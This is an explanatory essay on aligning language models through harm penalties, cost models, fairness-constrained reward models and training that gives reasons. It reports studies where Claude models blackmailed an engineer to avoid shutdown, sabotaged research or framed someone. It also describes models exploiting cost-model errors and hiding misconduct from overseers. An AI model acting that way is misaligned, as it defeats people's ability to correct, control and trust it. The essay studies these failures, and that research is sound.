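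Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed with people's safety judgments about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, both on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The improvement reflects both the new cost model and the fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The labeling is also strict. Any information that could help a wrongdoer is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a realistic answer to the novelist would probably be labeled unsafe.

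### Fairness constraints inside the reward model

The reward for helpfulness can also cause ethical problems. If the people who compare answers favor some groups, the reward model learns this bias, and reinforcement learning passes it on to the language model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FARO, a method that adds fairness constraints to the training of the reward model.

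FARO treats the reward model as a classifier that is right when it scores people's preferred answer higher. Its version of demographic parity requires the reward model to give people's choices the same average probability in every group. To limit the number of constraints, FARO compares every group with a single reference group. If two groups are each within 2 points of the reference group, they can't be more than 4 points apart. The Lagrangian method sets the weights on the constraints.

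This criterion requires equal agreement with people's choices, whether or not those choices are fair. A reward model that learned every group's prejudices equally well would satisfy it.

Choi and colleagues tested FARO on questions that mention people from different groups but don't give enough information to choose between them. The correct response is that the answer is unknown, and the bias score measures how much a model relies on stereotypes instead. Their version of counterfactual fairness requires parity among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

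| Bias score | Original model | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Every constraint lowered bias on these questions. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3. But the baseline was the original language models, not a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so ordinary preference training may explain part of the improvement. Differences between the three versions of FARO suggest that the choice of constraint also matters, especially for Gemma.

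In another test, the researchers drew ten answers from each language model and used the reward model to pick one. For Gemma, the best version of FARO reduced toxicity to 19% of its level in directly sampled answers. For the other two models, toxicity stayed at 91% or more of that level under every version.

Choi and colleagues prove that a language model trained on a fair reward should be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. Their benchmark results don't test this, because they used the reward model only to score answers or choose among them. Chittepu and colleagues also left the language model unchanged. They sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Their results came close to those of methods that retrain the model. A system's harm score can therefore improve a good deal while the language model's own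 tendencies stay the same.

### How harm penalties differ from fairness penalties

A fairness penalty compares statistics for whole groups, while a cost model scores each answer separately, which helps training in most respects. The developer doesn't need to know anybody's race or sex, or to have enough members of a small group to measure a rate. A penalty on a gap in average scores pushes everyone in a group the same way, but a cost model can distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one to the same person. It also doesn't reward leveling down, because giving one user a worse answer doesn't lower the cost of an answer to another.

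Scoring answers separately misses patterns that appear only across answers, such as the gaps in interview rates that Karvonen and Marks found. Each rejection could look polite and reasonable on its own, so a cost model would have nothing to penalize. A developer who cares about such gaps still needs group statistics.

Harm penalties also rely on a less certain measurement than fairness penalties do. Anyone with a lender's records can calculate the gap in approval rates, but a harm score is itself a model's prediction. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model, which produces these scores, mistook safe answers for harmful ones, or the reverse, in about 14% of test cases. A harm penalty can therefore fail to measure what matters ethically even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm.

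Earlier training also matters more for a language model than for a lender's network, which usually starts with random parameters and no notion of fairness. Before the penalty is applied, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text how people use words like "cruel" and "honest" and how they argue about right and wrong. This mostly helps, because training can draw on those concepts instead of building them from penalized examples. A penalty on a few kinds of cruelty might then reduce other kinds too.

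It can also hurt, because the same examples may fit more than one concept. A model that learns to refuse requests for weapons might learn to avoid causing harm or to avoid the topic. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

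Compared with a fairness penalty, the clearest disadvantage of a harm penalty is that the language model can search for answers that the cost model misrates. In step 3 of RLHF, the language model writes many answers, and training reinforces those with the best scores. Suppose the cost model wrongly rates 1% of harmful answers as harmless. If the language model produces 500 harmful answers during training, about five will get a good score. Training then makes answers like those five more common, so the cost model's error rate on the language model's output rises above 1%. A network can also satisfy a fairness penalty in an unintended way, such as by memorizing its training data, but a lender's model cannot write new loan applications until it finds one that the fairness formula misjudges.

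Developers can limit the damage from a cost model's errors by searching for those errors and retraining the cost model on them. Dai and colleagues did this between rounds. Their cost model's accuracy on test answers fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, probably because the second test set included cases that researchers had deliberately made harder. The share of harmful answers fell to 2.45%, and this result is more convincing because people, not the cost model, judged the final answers. But people can label only a small share of a widely used model's answers.

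### Training that gives reasons

A penalty indicates how bad an answer is but not why, so training favors any change that lowers the penalty. Developers can instead train a model on text that explains why some actions are better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The researchers tested Claude in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave in pursuit of a goal. It could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often they misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

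| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting nearly the same temptations helped surprisingly little. The examples became much more effective when the assistant discussed its values and obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice still worked as well, with less than a twentieth of the text.

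The quality of the advice about ethics mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct on these audits, while the model trained on advice performed best overall. They found a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations.

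This resembles overfitting to a fairness penalty, where the gap closes only for the people in the training data. It also makes the test less useful. A high rate of blackmail was a sign of wider problems before the training, but the rate is low afterward even though most of those problems may remain.

The researchers then trained models on documents that were unrelated to the test situations and resembled ordinary text instead of chat transcripts. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models trained on such documents kept their advantage when the researchers later used reinforcement learning to make models less harmful.

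Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the stories helped because Claude had learned from science fiction how AI characters behave, and relied on those expectations when its safety training did not cover a situation. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation. But they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

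In most of these experiments, the models learned by imitating text, without penalties. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the same prompts had similar effects, but they did not directly compare a penalty with an explanation. Their results are good evidence that training on correct behavior can leave a model's wider tendencies mostly unchanged, and that adding reasons can help. They are weaker evidence about how a well-designed harm penalty would perform.

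The models also showed signs of not having fully adopted the constitution. After training on the documents, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of good values without always applying it to itself.

### How far alignment training carries

Targeted training can have broad effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to reduce ten measurable problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and in audits with longer conversations. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used.

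These results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues. Chen and colleagues started with failures that existing benchmarks already measured well, and their agents could try many methods and keep those that worked. Blackmail in a fictional company was a symptom of a broader problem, and examples of resisting blackmail did not address the rest of it. A harm penalty is more likely to carry over when the developer knows which failure to correct and can check the correction on cases not used in training.

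Anthropic's researchers remain cautious about how often this happens. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after the encouraging results with advice and constitutional documents, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

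Penalizing visible signs of misconduct can also encourage a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Lindsey reports that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less about why they act as they do. A cost model that scores only written answers has the same limitation. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted toward inspecting a model's internal activations for misconduct that its text does not reveal.
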